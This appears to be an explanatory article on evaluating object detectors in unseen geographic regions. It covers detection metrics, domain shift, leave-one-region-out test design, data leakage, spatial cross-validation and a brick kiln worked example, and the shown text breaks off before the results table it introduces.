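# Object detectors in regions they were not trained on: how to test them, why they miss objects, and how to reduce the misses

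## How detectors work and how their errors are counted

An object detector finds things of a given kind in an image and marks where each one is. It learns to do this from images in which people have drawn a box around every object of interest and named its class. Researchers, companies and public agencies use detectors to map buildings after a hurricane, count animals in photographs from automatic cameras, spot cyclists from a moving car and locate small factories in satellite images.

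A detector's training images usually come from a few places, but the detector is then run on images from many others. It often does much worse far from where it was trained, and some of the drop may come from objects it misses without any sign. In the usual check, the leave-one-region-out test, a detector is trained on labelled images from all regions but one and tested on the remaining region, and this is repeated until each region has been the test region once. Interpreting the results requires exact definitions of a hit, a false alarm and a miss.

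### What a detector puts out

Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of detection under changed conditions, write the output for an image x as a set of triples:

f(x) = {(b₁, c₁, s₁), …, (b_N, c_N, s_N)}

Each b is a box, each c a class label and each s a confidence score, normally between 0 and 1. The number of triples, N, varies from image to image and can be zero. A detector can therefore return the same empty output for an image of empty fields as for an image full of objects it missed.

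Boxes can be upright, with sides parallel to the edges of the image, or rotated to fit the object. *Space to Policy* (Patel, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), which maps brick kilns in northern India from satellite images, uses rotated boxes because the area inside the box helps to estimate how many bricks a kiln can make, and an upright box around a kiln at an angle to the image edges would include a good deal of the surrounding field.

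Two-stage detectors propose patches of the image that might hold an object, then classify each patch and adjust its outline. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family that Patel and colleagues used, locate and classify objects in a single pass. Both kinds produce far more candidate boxes than there are objects, and several boxes often cover the same object. Where boxes overlap heavily, non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest score and drops the rest. A confidence threshold then removes every box that scores below it. Patel and colleagues set theirs at 0.25, accepting more false alarms to find more kilns. A detector can therefore miss an object because no candidate box covers it or because the box that does scores too low.

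### Matching boxes to objects

A detector's box almost never coincides exactly with the box that a person drew, so evaluators need a rule for "close enough". The standard measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area that the two boxes share / area that they cover together

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical boxes), and the most common threshold for a correct detection is 0.5. A kiln is about 150 metres across, or roughly 31 pixels in the images that Patel and colleagues used, where a pixel covers 4.77 metres. If the detector draws a box of the right size but 6 pixels too far east and 6 too far south, its box and the true box share 25 × 25 = 625 pixels and together cover 961 + 961 − 625 = 1,297. The IoU is therefore 0.48, and the detection fails. In free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, where a pixel covers 10 metres, the same kiln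 is only 15 pixels wide, and an error of 3 pixels in each direction is enough to make the detection fail.

Evaluation software goes through the detections from the highest score to the lowest. A detection is a true positive (TP) if it has the right class and sufficiently overlaps a labelled object that no earlier detection has matched. Otherwise it is a false positive (FP). A labelled object left without a match is a false negative (FN). There is no useful count of true negatives, because any image contains a huge number of possible boxes with no object in them.

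These rules can be harsher than common sense. The badly placed box above counts as two errors, a false positive and a false negative, although anyone using the map would have found the kiln. A perfectly placed box with the wrong class also counts as two errors if the evaluator scores each class separately.

The counts also depend on the people who drew the reference boxes. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators recheck four widely used image collections. They found that the main kind of label error was an unlabelled object, and that most of these objects were small, partly hidden or tightly packed. The scoring software records a false alarm when a detector finds an unlabelled object and nothing when the detector misses it.

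### Precision, recall and average precision

Two ratios summarise the counts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of detections that are real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. In an invented test region with five kilns, all of one type, a detector draws six boxes. The last two columns of the table give precision and recall when the threshold is just low enough to keep that row and every row above it.

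| Score | Matches a kiln? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.88 | yes | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.71 | no | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.42 | no | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | yes | 0.67 | 0.80 |

A threshold of 0.5 keeps four boxes, giving a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 keeps all six, which reduces precision to 0.67 and raises recall to 0.80. The detector produced no box for the fifth kiln at any score, so changing the threshold cannot recover it.

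Average precision (AP) removes the need to pick a threshold. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold falls. Because the curve is jagged, the usual convention is to take, at each level of recall, the highest precision reached at that recall or any higher one. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) sets out this convention for satellite and aerial images. In the example, this gives a precision of 1.00 up to a recall of 0.4, then 0.75 up to 0.6, then 0.67 up to 0.8, and zero beyond that, because the detector's recall never exceeds 0.8. Each step is 0.2 wide, so AP = 0.2 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) = 0.68. AP can never exceed the highest recall the detector reaches.

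AP depends on the convention used to compute it. It came into object detection with the 2007 edition of Pascal VOC, an image-recognition contest, according to the survey *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021). That edition computed AP from the curve at eleven evenly spaced levels of recall, which would turn the 0.68 above into 0.71. *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, by Padilla, Netto and da Silva, warns that different ways of interpolating the curve give different results. A gap of a few hundredths between two publications may therefore come from how AP was calculated.

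Mean average precision (mAP) is the unweighted average of AP over the classes. If the detector scores 0.68 on one type of kiln and 0.20 on another, its mAP is 0.44, even if the test region has a thousand examples of the first type and three of the second. Papers usually attach the overlap requirement to the name. For mAP50 a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5, for mAP75 it needs at least 0.75, and mAP50:95 is the average over ten requirements from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. If the box with score 0.88 in the example has an IoU of only 0.6, it counts as correct for mAP50 and as an error for mAP75, and AP falls from 0.68 under the first requirement to 0.40 under the second. Printing the versions side by side, as the supplement to *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* does, helps explain a drop in score. If a detector's mAP75 falls sharply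 in a new region while its mAP50 barely changes, it is probably still finding the objects but drawing less accurate boxes.

AP can stay the same while a detector misses more objects, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the table were half as high in a new region, the order would be unchanged and AP would stay at 0.68. But a map made with a threshold of 0.25 would keep four boxes instead of six, and recall would drop from 0.80 to 0.60. Anyone judging a map therefore needs precision and recall at the threshold the map-makers used, not just mAP.

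### Exclusion and inclusion errors

People who run welfare programmes have long distinguished two kinds of error, now called inclusion error and exclusion error. An inclusion error gives the benefit to someone outside the priority group, and an exclusion error fails to reach someone inside it. Cornia and Stewart's *Two Errors of Targeting* looked at food programmes in nine countries and sorted most of their defects into these two kinds, treating reaching the priority group as the programmes' main purpose.

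The *Methodological Note on Targeting Errors Measurement* (2025) from the World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, gives an example in which 70 out of 100 people are vulnerable. The eligibility criteria admit 50 people, of whom 40 are vulnerable and 10 are not. The inclusion error is 10 of the 50 people admitted, or 20%, and the exclusion error is 30 of the 70 vulnerable people, or 43%. If the vulnerable people were kilns and the people admitted were detections, the detector would have a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.57. The inclusion error rate is therefore 1 minus precision, and the exclusion error rate is 1 minus recall. Patel and colleagues applied these terms to kilns, using "exclusion errors" for the kilns their detector missed.

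Both rates depend on who or what counts as a target. Grosh, Leite and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, illustrate this with Bolsa Escola, a Brazilian grant for families with children at school. Measured against a national poverty line, the programme left out 74% of poor households, and 25% of recipients were not poor. But the grant was meant only for families with children aged 7 to 14 and incomes below a lower limit. Measured against that rule, with the same survey, it left out 51% of eligible households, and 41% of recipients were ineligible. A detector's error rates similarly depend on the instructions given to the people who labelled the images, which determine whether a disused kiln counts as a correct detection or a false alarm.

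Exclusion errors (misses) can matter more than inclusion errors (false alarms) because they are harder to find. Checking every box on a finished map measures the detector's precision but not its recall, since the objects it missed have no boxes. To measure recall, someone has to search at least some of the images without relying on the detector. WFP has the same problem with its field surveys. If a survey includes no sample of people who received nothing, staff can calculate the inclusion error but not the exclusion error.

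### Four kinds of domain shift

A domain is a set of images with a common origin, and a domain shift is a difference between the images a detector was trained on and the images it is used on. Moving a detector to another region can cause at least four kinds of domain shift.

Images from a new region may look different from the training images. The same satellite can record two regions in different colours. *Training Domain-invariant Object Detector Faster with Feature Replay and Slow Learner* (2021) lists this problem alongside changes in viewing angle, atmosphere and sensor. The objects can also look different, as mailboxes do between the United States and Asia.

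The mix of classes may differ between regions. Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023) compared photographs from the United States and Asia in their *GeoNet* collection and found that railway stations and monasteries were common in the Asian images and baseball stadiums in the American ones. A detector trained on only a few examples of a class may be used in a region where that class is the most common.

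An object's surroundings may differ between regions. Living rooms on both continents have sofas and tables, but their floors and walls look different. Models rely on background more than one might expect. Kilns, for instance, often stand near rivers, where the clay is good, so a detector trained only on such places could learn to use the river as evidence of a kiln.

Kalluri and colleagues put these differences into one formula. Let y be the class, f the part of the image that shows the object and b everything around it. If f and b are independent once the class is known, a simplification they state openly, then

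P(image, y) = P(b | y) × P(f | y) × P(y)

The factors stand for the surroundings, the object's appearance and the class mix, and any of them can change between regions. Each kind of shift needs a different remedy. For example, correcting for a new class mix usually assumes that each class still looks the same, which is rarely true between distant regions.

The formula assumes that y means the same thing everywhere, but labelling rules may differ too. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerlev, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) compares street-image datasets used in driving research. Cityscapes, filmed mostly in German cities, labels the cyclist and the bicycle with separate boxes, while Waymo's dataset, from American cities, uses one box for both. A detector trained on Cityscapes and tested on Waymo's images may find every cyclist and still produce false positives, because it draws two boxes where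 the test expects one. If neither overlaps enough with the combined box, the software also counts a miss. Making the detector better at recognising objects will not fix this, so the evaluator has to make the labels consistent before the test.

### Generalisation and adaptation

Methods for handling domain shift differ in what data they use from the new region. Domain generalisation uses none. The supplement to *Benchmarking Object Detectors* defines the training set for this task as the union of one or more source domains, and the target domain as one whose distribution differs from each of them. A detector trained on several sources has at least some evidence of what varies from place to place, while one trained on a single source has only one example of what a place can look like. A leave-one-region-out test with three or more regions tests multi-source generalisation, because at least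 two regions remain for training.

Domain adaptation adjusts the model with images from the place where it will work. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the usual set-up, in which the source images have labels and the new images don't. In some variants, a few of the new images are labelled. In others, the trained model is available but the source images are not.

Whether a detector can be adapted to a new region depends partly on the application. Anyone mapping a state from space already has satellite images of it, so adaptation is nearly always possible, whereas a car entering an unfamiliar city has to detect objects on the first street without having seen images of the city. The distinction also matters for testing. If the developers train on images from the left-out region, even without labels, the leave-one-region-out test measures adaptation, and its score no longer shows how the detector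 would do in a region from which they had no images.

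## Designing a test on a region the detector has never seen

A leave-one-region-out score predicts a detector's performance in deployment well only if the left-out region differs from the training regions in much the same way as the deployment region does. Designing the test therefore starts with identifying where the detector will be used.

### Which deployment the test imitates

Suppose an agency has labelled kilns in thirty districts of a state and wants to map the other forty. Most of the forty lie close to a labelled district and share its soil, field patterns and kiln types. Another agency has labels for a whole state and wants to map a country that has no labels. The second agency needs a harder test than the first, but using that test for the state map would underestimate the map's accuracy.

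Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, treat these cases as two ends of a continuum. They study maps of quantities such as forest biomass, which people measure at some points and a model predicts everywhere else. The model interpolates if the points cover the area evenly and extrapolates if the area contains no points. Most projects fall somewhere between, because the points sit in a few dense clusters and the gaps between clusters can be as hard for a model as new territory. To place a project on the continuum, they compare the distances from every location on the map to its nearest measured point with the distances from every measured point to its nearest measured neighbour. The more the two sets of distances differ, the more the model has to extrapolate.

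These distances can also guide the design of the test. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that drops training samples around each test point until the distances between test and training points match the distances between the places to be mapped and the training data. Someone testing a detector can do this roughly by hand. If half the villages on the planned map lie more than 40 km from the nearest labelled image, a random split that usually leaves a training tile 500 metres from each test tile is far too easy, and leaving out a region 900 km away is probably too hard. Distance is only a rough guide, since two places 900 km apart on the same plain may look alike.

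Many published tests don't use a region the detector has never seen. *Do Deep Learning Models Generalize to Overhead Imagery from Novel Geographic Domains?* points out that most benchmark results for satellite and aerial images come from tests on roughly the same locations as the training images. *What you get is not always what you see* (2022), a paper on detecting solar panels from above, warns that the usual evaluations may be optimistic because of common limitations in how researchers validate their models.

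### Drawing the regions

The size of the held-out regions can change the score a great deal. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) tests a model that identifies poor areas of Sri Lanka from mobile phone and satellite data. With a 25% budget, the model's recall was 0.870 when small local divisions went to training or testing at random, and 0.829 when all the divisions in a larger district stayed together. Leaving out whole provinces one at a time gave recalls from 0.461 in Northern Province to 0.944 in Western Province. The random score suits a survey with scattered gaps, and the district score suits an unsurveyed district with surveyed neighbours. The province scores are the best guide to a part of the country with no survey at all.

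Administrative boundaries are a convenient way to choose the test region because agencies usually collect labels and make decisions by district or state. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* (2026) leaves out one county at a time and, in separate experiments, whole continents. But neighboring counties often share a landscape, so the training set may contain fields from just across the border that are nearly identical to those in the left-out county. Building styles and plot sizes usually differ more between countries, and sometimes different people drew the labels.

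Splitting the data by climate zone tests whether a detector works on new vegetation and ground. *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* splits one of its datasets this way. One country can lie in two zones, however, so the detector may already have trained on buildings like those in the left-out zone. A designer can also split by distance, excluding all training images within some radius of the test images and then widening the radius to see how fast the score falls.

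Images from different regions often differ in camera and date as well as place. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models on data from new sources, includes a task of finding wheat heads in photographs taken from above. Each domain in this task is one photo session, with its own field, date and camera, so a drop in accuracy between sessions may come from any of these. If a detector will use the same satellite and season everywhere, the test images should come from that satellite and season too. Otherwise the score includes the effect of camera or season changes that the detector won't encounter in use.

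It also helps to count the objects of each class in each region before training. A class that occurs only in the left-out region will have a recall of zero, because the detector had no examples to learn from. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) describes the general problem in ecology. Leaving out a block of land along a gradient, such as temperature from south to north, can remove a whole range of conditions from the training data. The model then has to extrapolate in the test, even if its planned use doesn't require it.

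### Four designs

The table compares the common designs for R regions.

| Design | Models to train | Scores | Deployment it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 1 | 1 | Filling small gaps between labelled tiles |
| Leave-one-region-out | R | R | Taking a detector trained on all available labels to a new region |
| One region to many | 1 | R − 1 | Extending a pilot project |
| Full train-by-test grid | R | R × R | Any single-region detector in any region, including its own |

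A random split gives a fair estimate of a detector's performance when the labelled tiles are a random sample of the area to be mapped. For a new region, it usually overestimates performance by a large margin.

In the one-region-to-many design, a poor result may come from training on a single region or from training on fewer objects, since the training set usually has both limitations.

The full grid gives scores in both directions for each pair of regions. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, built such a grid from two collections of street scenes and two of everyday photographs. They trained the same type of detector on each collection, with the same schedule, and in the main comparison scored only the classes that both collections in a pair label. Often, a detector trained on one collection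 did fairly well on another, while a detector trained on the second did badly on the first. A test in one direction would have hidden this. *Spatial Generalization of Satellite Image Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) criticizes studies of vegetation and land-cover mapping for seldom reporting the performance loss for each direction and each class.

In a grid, the fair comparison is between detectors tested on the same region, because the images are the same. One detector's scores in different regions also depend on how hard each region is.

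Leave-one-region-out is the best main test for most mapping projects, because the developers will train the final detector on every label they have. The grid requires training the same number of models and is a useful supplement when one region's labels turn out to be poor training data for another region.

### The procedure

1. Write down where the detector will work, and measure how far those places lie from the labelled images.
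2. Draw regions so that each one lies about that far from the rest. Apply one set of labelling rules everywhere, and check that every class occurs in at least two regions.
3. Assign land to regions before cutting any image into tiles. Where two regions touch, leave an unused strip between them.
4. Divide each region into blocks several tiles wide. Set some aside as test blocks and keep the others as possible training blocks, again with a gap between them.
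5. Pick one region to leave out and another as the validation region. Train on the remaining regions, and use the validation region to decide when to stop training, which settings to use and where to put the score threshold.
6. Run the detector once on the left-out region's test blocks. Record true positives, false positives and false negatives at the chosen threshold, and save all the boxes with their scores so that the whole precision-recall curve can be drawn.
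7. Train a matched in-region model with the same settings and the same amount of data, replacing some of the training images with images from the left-out region's training blocks. Choose its threshold by the same rule, and score it on the same test blocks.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 with at least three random seeds, since two training runs on identical data can give different detectors.
9. Do all this for every region, then report each region's result, the worst one and an interval that comes from resampling regions.

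With four regions and three seeds, this takes 24 training runs, not counting tuning. Steps 5 and 6 leave only two regions for training. Once the settings and threshold are fixed, the validation region can go back into the training set, as long as nobody changes the settings afterwards.

### Leaks

A leak is any route by which information about the test images reaches the training process. It makes a detector look better than it will be in use.

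Overlapping tiles are the simplest way for the same object to end up in both the training and test sets. Satellite images are too large for a detector to process whole, so developers cut them into tiles, usually with some overlap so that an object cut off at the edge of one tile appears whole in another. Patel and colleagues used tiles 640 pixels wide that overlap by 64 pixels. A kiln about 31 pixels across can fit inside the overlap and appear whole in both tiles. If a random split puts one tile in the training set and the other in the test set, the detector is tested on a kiln it was trained on.

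Removing the overlap between tiles doesn't solve the problem, because neighbouring tiles still share soil, roads, light and often the same satellite pass. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which draws road maps from a car's sensors and aerial images, gives an idea of the size of the effect on nuScenes, a well-known driving dataset. In the original split, 5,295 of the 6,019 validation samples came from places that the training data also covered. The model reached a mAP of 87.2 on those samples, against 54.0 on the 283 samples from places that were largely new. The second group is small, and its streets may also be harder, but an average over all 6,019 samples would barely reflect its lower score.

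*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) reports a similar contrast for finding people in HIT-UAV, a public set of drone images. Recall was 32.7% on the published split, where training and test frames come from the same blocks of ground, and 12.3% when whole blocks were held out of training. The lower figure may still be too high, because part of the detector had been chosen using frames from some of the held-out blocks. The paper calls the comparison exploratory and does not attribute the whole difference to leakage, since detecting people in a new block is also harder.

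A random split can also distort a leave-one-region-out study. If the in-region model trains on tiles next to its test tiles, the in-region score rises and the loss from moving to a new region looks larger than it is. This is why step 4 separates training and test blocks inside each region.

Tuning leaks are easy to miss because the test images never enter the training set. Developers usually train until the score on some validation images stops improving. If those images come from the left-out region, they end up picking the version of the detector that happens to suit that region. The same thing happens when they try ten architectures on the region and report the best. *WILDS* avoids this by tuning on a separate validation set, whose domains differ from both the training and the test domains. Linnenbrink and colleagues similarly warn about using the same cross-validation both to choose a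 model and to estimate its accuracy.

Information about the test region can also leak in earlier, when the model is chosen. Patel and colleagues chose their YOLO version on a random split of all four regions and then used it in the leave-one-region-out test, so images from each left-out region influenced the choice. The effect is probably small because they compared only six versions. Rescaling input features with averages that include the left-out region also leaks information about it, so *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* computes its averages from the training counties alone.

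Pretraining is harder to judge. Most detectors start from a model already trained on another large image collection, which may include pictures of the left-out region. If those pictures came with labels for the same objects, the region is no longer new to the detector. If they had no labels, the test is still a fair imitation of real use as long as the pretraining images also cover the places where the detector will be used, as they would for a model pretrained on unlabelled satellite images of the whole world. If the images cover the test region but not those places, the test overstates how well the detector will perform there.

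Developers often can't find out what the pretraining set contained. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* lists this as an open problem in its own results, because it could not confirm that the feature-extraction stage kept test areas separate. A practical check is to repeat the test with a starting model whose training images are known and see whether the ranking of regions changes.

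### The matched in-region model

A detector may score 0.80 in the regions it was trained on and 0.50 in a new one for reasons that have little to do with distance. The new region's kilns may be smaller or closer together, so that any detector would find fewer of them. *WILDS* gives the example of wheat heads, which are harder to tell apart in densely planted fields, even for a detector trained on such fields.

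Call the detector trained without region r model A, and the one trained with some images from r model B. The usual calculation of the loss, which compares A's score at home with its score in r, splits into two parts:

A at home − A in r = (A at home − B in r) + (B in r − A in r)

The first bracket mostly reflects how hard region r is. The second is the loss from having no training images from r. If B reaches a recall of 0.65 in r, the apparent loss of 0.30 consists of 0.15 from difficulty and 0.15 from the missing local images. Labelling images in r could recover only the second part.

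*Benchmarking Object Detectors* reports its losses as a percentage of the in-region score:

performance drop = 100 × (mAP in-region − mAP out-of-region) / mAP in-region

In the experiments with several source regions, the in-region mAP is an average over those sources. The in-region and out-of-region scores therefore come from different images, and the percentage drop includes differences in difficulty between them. Percentages can also mislead when scores are low. A fall from 0.10 to 0.05 and one from 0.80 to 0.40 are both 50%.

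A and B should train on the same amount of data. If B gets all of A's images plus those from r, it may do better only because it has more examples. *Mapping and Classification of Trees Outside Forests using Deep Learning* (2025) compares a model trained on three study areas with one trained on all of them. That is a sensible check on whether a model copes with unseen areas, but on its own it can't separate the benefit of training on local images from the benefit of training on more images. For sparse objects such as kilns, the designer should match the number of labelled objects as well as images, because a thousand tiles from a region with few kilns give the model much less to learn from than a thousand from a region with many.

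The ideal comparison would train B only on images from r, but that takes as many labels from r as from all the other regions together. *WILDS* instead replaces some of the training data with data from the test domains, keeping the total about the same. On the wheat task, the model trained on this mixture reached an accuracy of 63.3 on the test images, and the model trained without test-domain data reached 49.6, a loss of 13.7 points. Both models used settings tuned for unseen domains, so the mixed model's score is slightly low and the true loss is slightly larger.

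The labels used to train B can't also be used to test it, so the matched comparison reduces the size of the test set. *WILDS* had to change its wheat test set for this reason, and its baseline detector scored 49.6 on the changed set against 51.2 on the official one. In a region with only 150 kilns, setting aside a third for training leaves 100 for the test. Dividing the region into three groups of blocks and training B three times, each time testing it on the group it did not train on, can allow every kiln to be used once for testing.

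Both models need to be scored on precision and recall at a stated threshold, and the choice of threshold can hide part of the drop in performance. In the HIT-UAV experiment, *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* set the thresholds to give 0.1 false alarms per frame on the validation images. On the test images, the detector gave 0.11 false alarms per frame under the published split and 0.18 with whole blocks left out. It also found fewer than half as many people with blocks left out as under the published split, and the gap in recall would probably have been even wider at equal false-alarm rates.

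The whole precision-recall curve shows whether a lower threshold could recover the missed objects. If detector A reaches the same recall as B at a lower threshold, with a precision the map-makers can accept, A finds the objects but gives them low scores. If A's curve stops at a recall of 0.5 while B's continues to 0.8, no change of threshold will bring A up to B's recall.

### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

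Ecologists and map-makers have argued for years about testing on held-out regions, mostly calling it spatial cross-validation. In cross-validation, researchers divide the labelled data into parts, called folds, and test on each fold in turn after training on the others. Random cross-validation assigns points to folds by chance, while spatial cross-validation puts nearby points in the same fold. Leave-one-region-out is one form of spatial cross-validation.

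Roberts and colleagues argue against random folds because nearby places tend to be alike. A randomly chosen test point therefore usually has a close match in the training data, and a model can score well by learning local patterns that don't hold elsewhere. In their simulations and case studies, random folds underestimated the error on new data, and blocked folds came closer to it.

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, showed how large the effect can be. They used forest inventories covering 11.8 million trees in central Africa to train a model that predicts the weight of living wood per hectare from satellite and environmental data. With random folds, the model explained 53% of the variation (R²). With 44 spatial clusters as folds, it explained 14%, and its typical error was 77.5 tonnes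 per hectare, hardly better than the 82 from predicting the average everywhere.

They then tested the model on one point at a time, excluding all training data within a radius that they gradually increased. R² fell from 0.50 with no exclusion to about 0.15 at 50 km and almost nothing beyond 100 km. A model given only each point's coordinates did about as well as the one given satellite and climate data. The satellite and climate values were enough to locate a point to within about 25 km, so the model was in effect using them to identify the location and predict from nearby training points.

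Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reply that a map's accuracy is a property of a definite area, which established statistical methods can estimate. They propose checking the map at a probability sample of locations, in which every location in the area has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. The resulting estimate is unbiased no matter how similar neighbouring places are.

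To test the alternatives, they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth. They drew 500 training points from it, trained a model and estimated its error in several ways, repeating this 500 times for each of three patterns of training points. The estimate from the probability sample was right on average for all three patterns. Random folds gave nearly correct estimates when the training points were spread over the area, but underestimated the error when the points were clustered. The spatial methods overestimated the error for all three patterns because they tested the model only at places far from its training points, while much of the map was close to them.

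Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, traces much of the disagreement to two different quantities. One is the accuracy of a finished map over the area it covers, which a probability sample estimates. The other is how well a model will do in places unlike those in its training data, for which a spatial hold-out is more suitable. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) found benefits in spatial folds for judging models, but likewise presents its results as unlikely to carry over to map accuracy. Wadoux and colleagues doubt that the distinction is this clear, and ask what validating a model could mean if it isn't validating the map it makes. For a detector, the two can be separate, because an agency may have to decide whether to use it in a country before any map of that country exists.

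An agency that has finished a map of one state should check a probability sample of places in that state. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, also recommends this, but notes that probability sampling isn't feasible for every map. An agency about to use the detector in a new country has no map there to sample yet, so leave-one-region-out testing gives the best available forecast of how the detector will perform.

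The estimated accuracy may still be too high. When Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment, they added a case in which the model had to predict for an area with no training points. Every kind of cross-validation overestimated accuracy there, including spatial folds and folds matched to the prediction distances, because no split of the training data could reproduce conditions that were absent from it. They recommend relying on the estimated accuracy only where conditions resemble the training data. For detectors, this means that a good leave-one-region-out score among four wheat-growing plains is weak evidence of accuracy in a mountain valley.

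### Uncertainty with few regions

A leave-one-region-out study often has only four or five regions, and an average over them can hide a poor result in one. In the Sri Lankan poverty test, the same model's results ranged from 0.461 to 0.944 depending on the province. For classifying buildings and land use in satellite images, *WILDS* therefore scores models by their accuracy in the worst of five world regions.

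A report should give the results for every region with the matched model beside them, as in this invented example for recall:

| Left-out region | Model without the region | Matched in-region model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| East | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| South | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| West | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The mean gives each region equal weight. Pooling all the objects would give more weight to regions with more objects. That is right for forecasting the total number of misses if the new places have a similar mix, but it can hide a bad result in a region with few objects. The worst region's score depends partly on how many regions are tested, since the lowest of twenty scores will usually be lower than the lowest of four, even for the same detector. A region with a dozen objects can also come last by chance.

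Suppose each of these regions has 250 labelled objects. Treating all 1,000 as independent gives a 95% interval for recall of about 0.47 to 0.53. That interval describes how precisely the study has measured recall in these four regions, but recall in a fifth could easily be 0.25 or 0.70.

To generalize to the next region, the analyst has to resample regions. A bootstrap draws four regions at random from the four, with repeats allowed, takes their mean recall, and repeats this many times. For this table, the middle 95% of the means runs from about 0.33 to 0.65. Even that is too narrow, because four regions rarely include the extremes. An ordinary t-interval, which allows for the small number of regions, runs from 0.20 to 0.80. Both intervals are for the average recall over many regions like these. They assume the four are roughly a random draw from the places of interest, but developers usually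 pick regions for other reasons.

The loss in recall can be estimated more precisely than recall itself, because a hard region lowers both models' scores. The analyst should keep each region's two scores together when resampling, which here gives an interval of about 0.08 to 0.25 for the loss. Four regions are still thin evidence, because all four losses would be positive one time in sixteen even if leaving a region out made no difference.

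Resampling within a left-out region shows whether one method really beats another there. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* resamples whole fields within each left-out county, because pixels from the same field are nearly identical, and compares methods on the same resamples. For a detector, the equivalent unit to resample is a block of land.

Scores also vary between training runs. On the wheat task, *WILDS* found that the out-of-region score had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across runs, which is small next to the 13.7-point drop. On a task of spotting tumours in tissue from a new hospital, the standard deviation was 6.4 points, enough for a single run to be badly misleading.

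If the true recall varies between regions with a standard deviation s, and each of R regions has n labelled objects, the variance of the average recall is roughly

(s² + p(1 − p)/n) / R

where p is the typical recall. Take s = 0.18, p = 0.5 and n = 250. The first term is 0.032 and the second is 0.001, so labelling four times as many objects in every region would reduce the variance by only about 2%. Doubling the number of regions would halve it. Someone with a fixed labelling budget who wants to know how a detector will do in the next region should spend it on more regions, even if each one gets fewer labels.

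## A worked example: the four-region brick kiln test

Patel and colleagues ran a leave-one-region-out test on brick kilns in India and published counts of hits, false alarms and misses as well as mAP. Readers can use the counts to check the results by hand, and some of the published figures are inconsistent with each other.

### The kilns and the four regions

Brick kilns are a large source of air pollution in South Asia. *SentinelKilnDB* (Mondal, Parab and colleagues, 2025), a later dataset from the same research group, puts brick kilns' share of ambient pollution on the Indo-Gangetic Plain at 8 to 14%. The detector had to tell three types of kiln apart. Fixed-chimney kilns are the traditional design, and circular kilns are an older version of it. Zigzag kilns are newer and 40% more fuel-efficient than fixed-chimney kilns, according to *Dataset*, a page from that group, the Sustainability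 Lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar. An inspector who wants to know which owners have switched to cleaner kilns needs each kiln's type as well as its location.

The group picked four regions that were polluted, populous or likely to contain kilns. People divided them into 1 km² squares, searched every square in high-resolution images, drew a rotated box around each kiln and recorded its type. They then transferred the boxes to the coarser 4.77-metre satellite images that the detector would use. The work took 125 hours. Because people searched every square without help from a detector, the labels can be used to measure recall.

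Sustainability Lab's *Brick Kiln Dataset* gives the results by type:

| Region | Area (km²) | Circular | Fixed-chimney | Zigzag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi and surroundings | 6,937 | 2 | 35 | 746 | 783 |
| Lucknow and surroundings | 3,962 | 26 | 225 | 241 | 492 |
| West Bengal, small area | 639 | 0 | 89 | 110 | 199 |
| Ahmedabad and a 10 km buffer | 3,480 | 38 | 108 | 1 | 147 |
| Total | 15,018 | 66 | 457 | 1,098 | 1,621 |

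Patel and colleagues chose these regions partly because an air quality expert expected kilns there, so the test contains little evidence about false alarms in districts with almost no kilns. The test also only partly matches the planned use. They went on to map five states on the Indo-Gangetic Plain (Uttar Pradesh, Bihar, West Bengal, Haryana and Punjab). Ahmedabad is in Gujarat, outside all five, so leaving it out tests a larger geographic shift than their map required.

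### The scores

The group compared six YOLO models on a random split. YOLO11m, the medium-sized YOLO11, with rotated boxes, had the highest weighted mAP, at 0.71. It scored 0.73 on circular kilns, 0.61 on fixed-chimney kilns and 0.83 on Zigzag kilns (Sustainability Lab, *Model Selection and Results*).

Patel and colleagues then trained the same model four times, each time on three regions, and tested it on the region left out. Weighted mAP fell to between 0.04 and 0.32. In the table, the counts for single regions are calculated from the published precision and recall, so they may be off by about 15. The pooled counts are exact.

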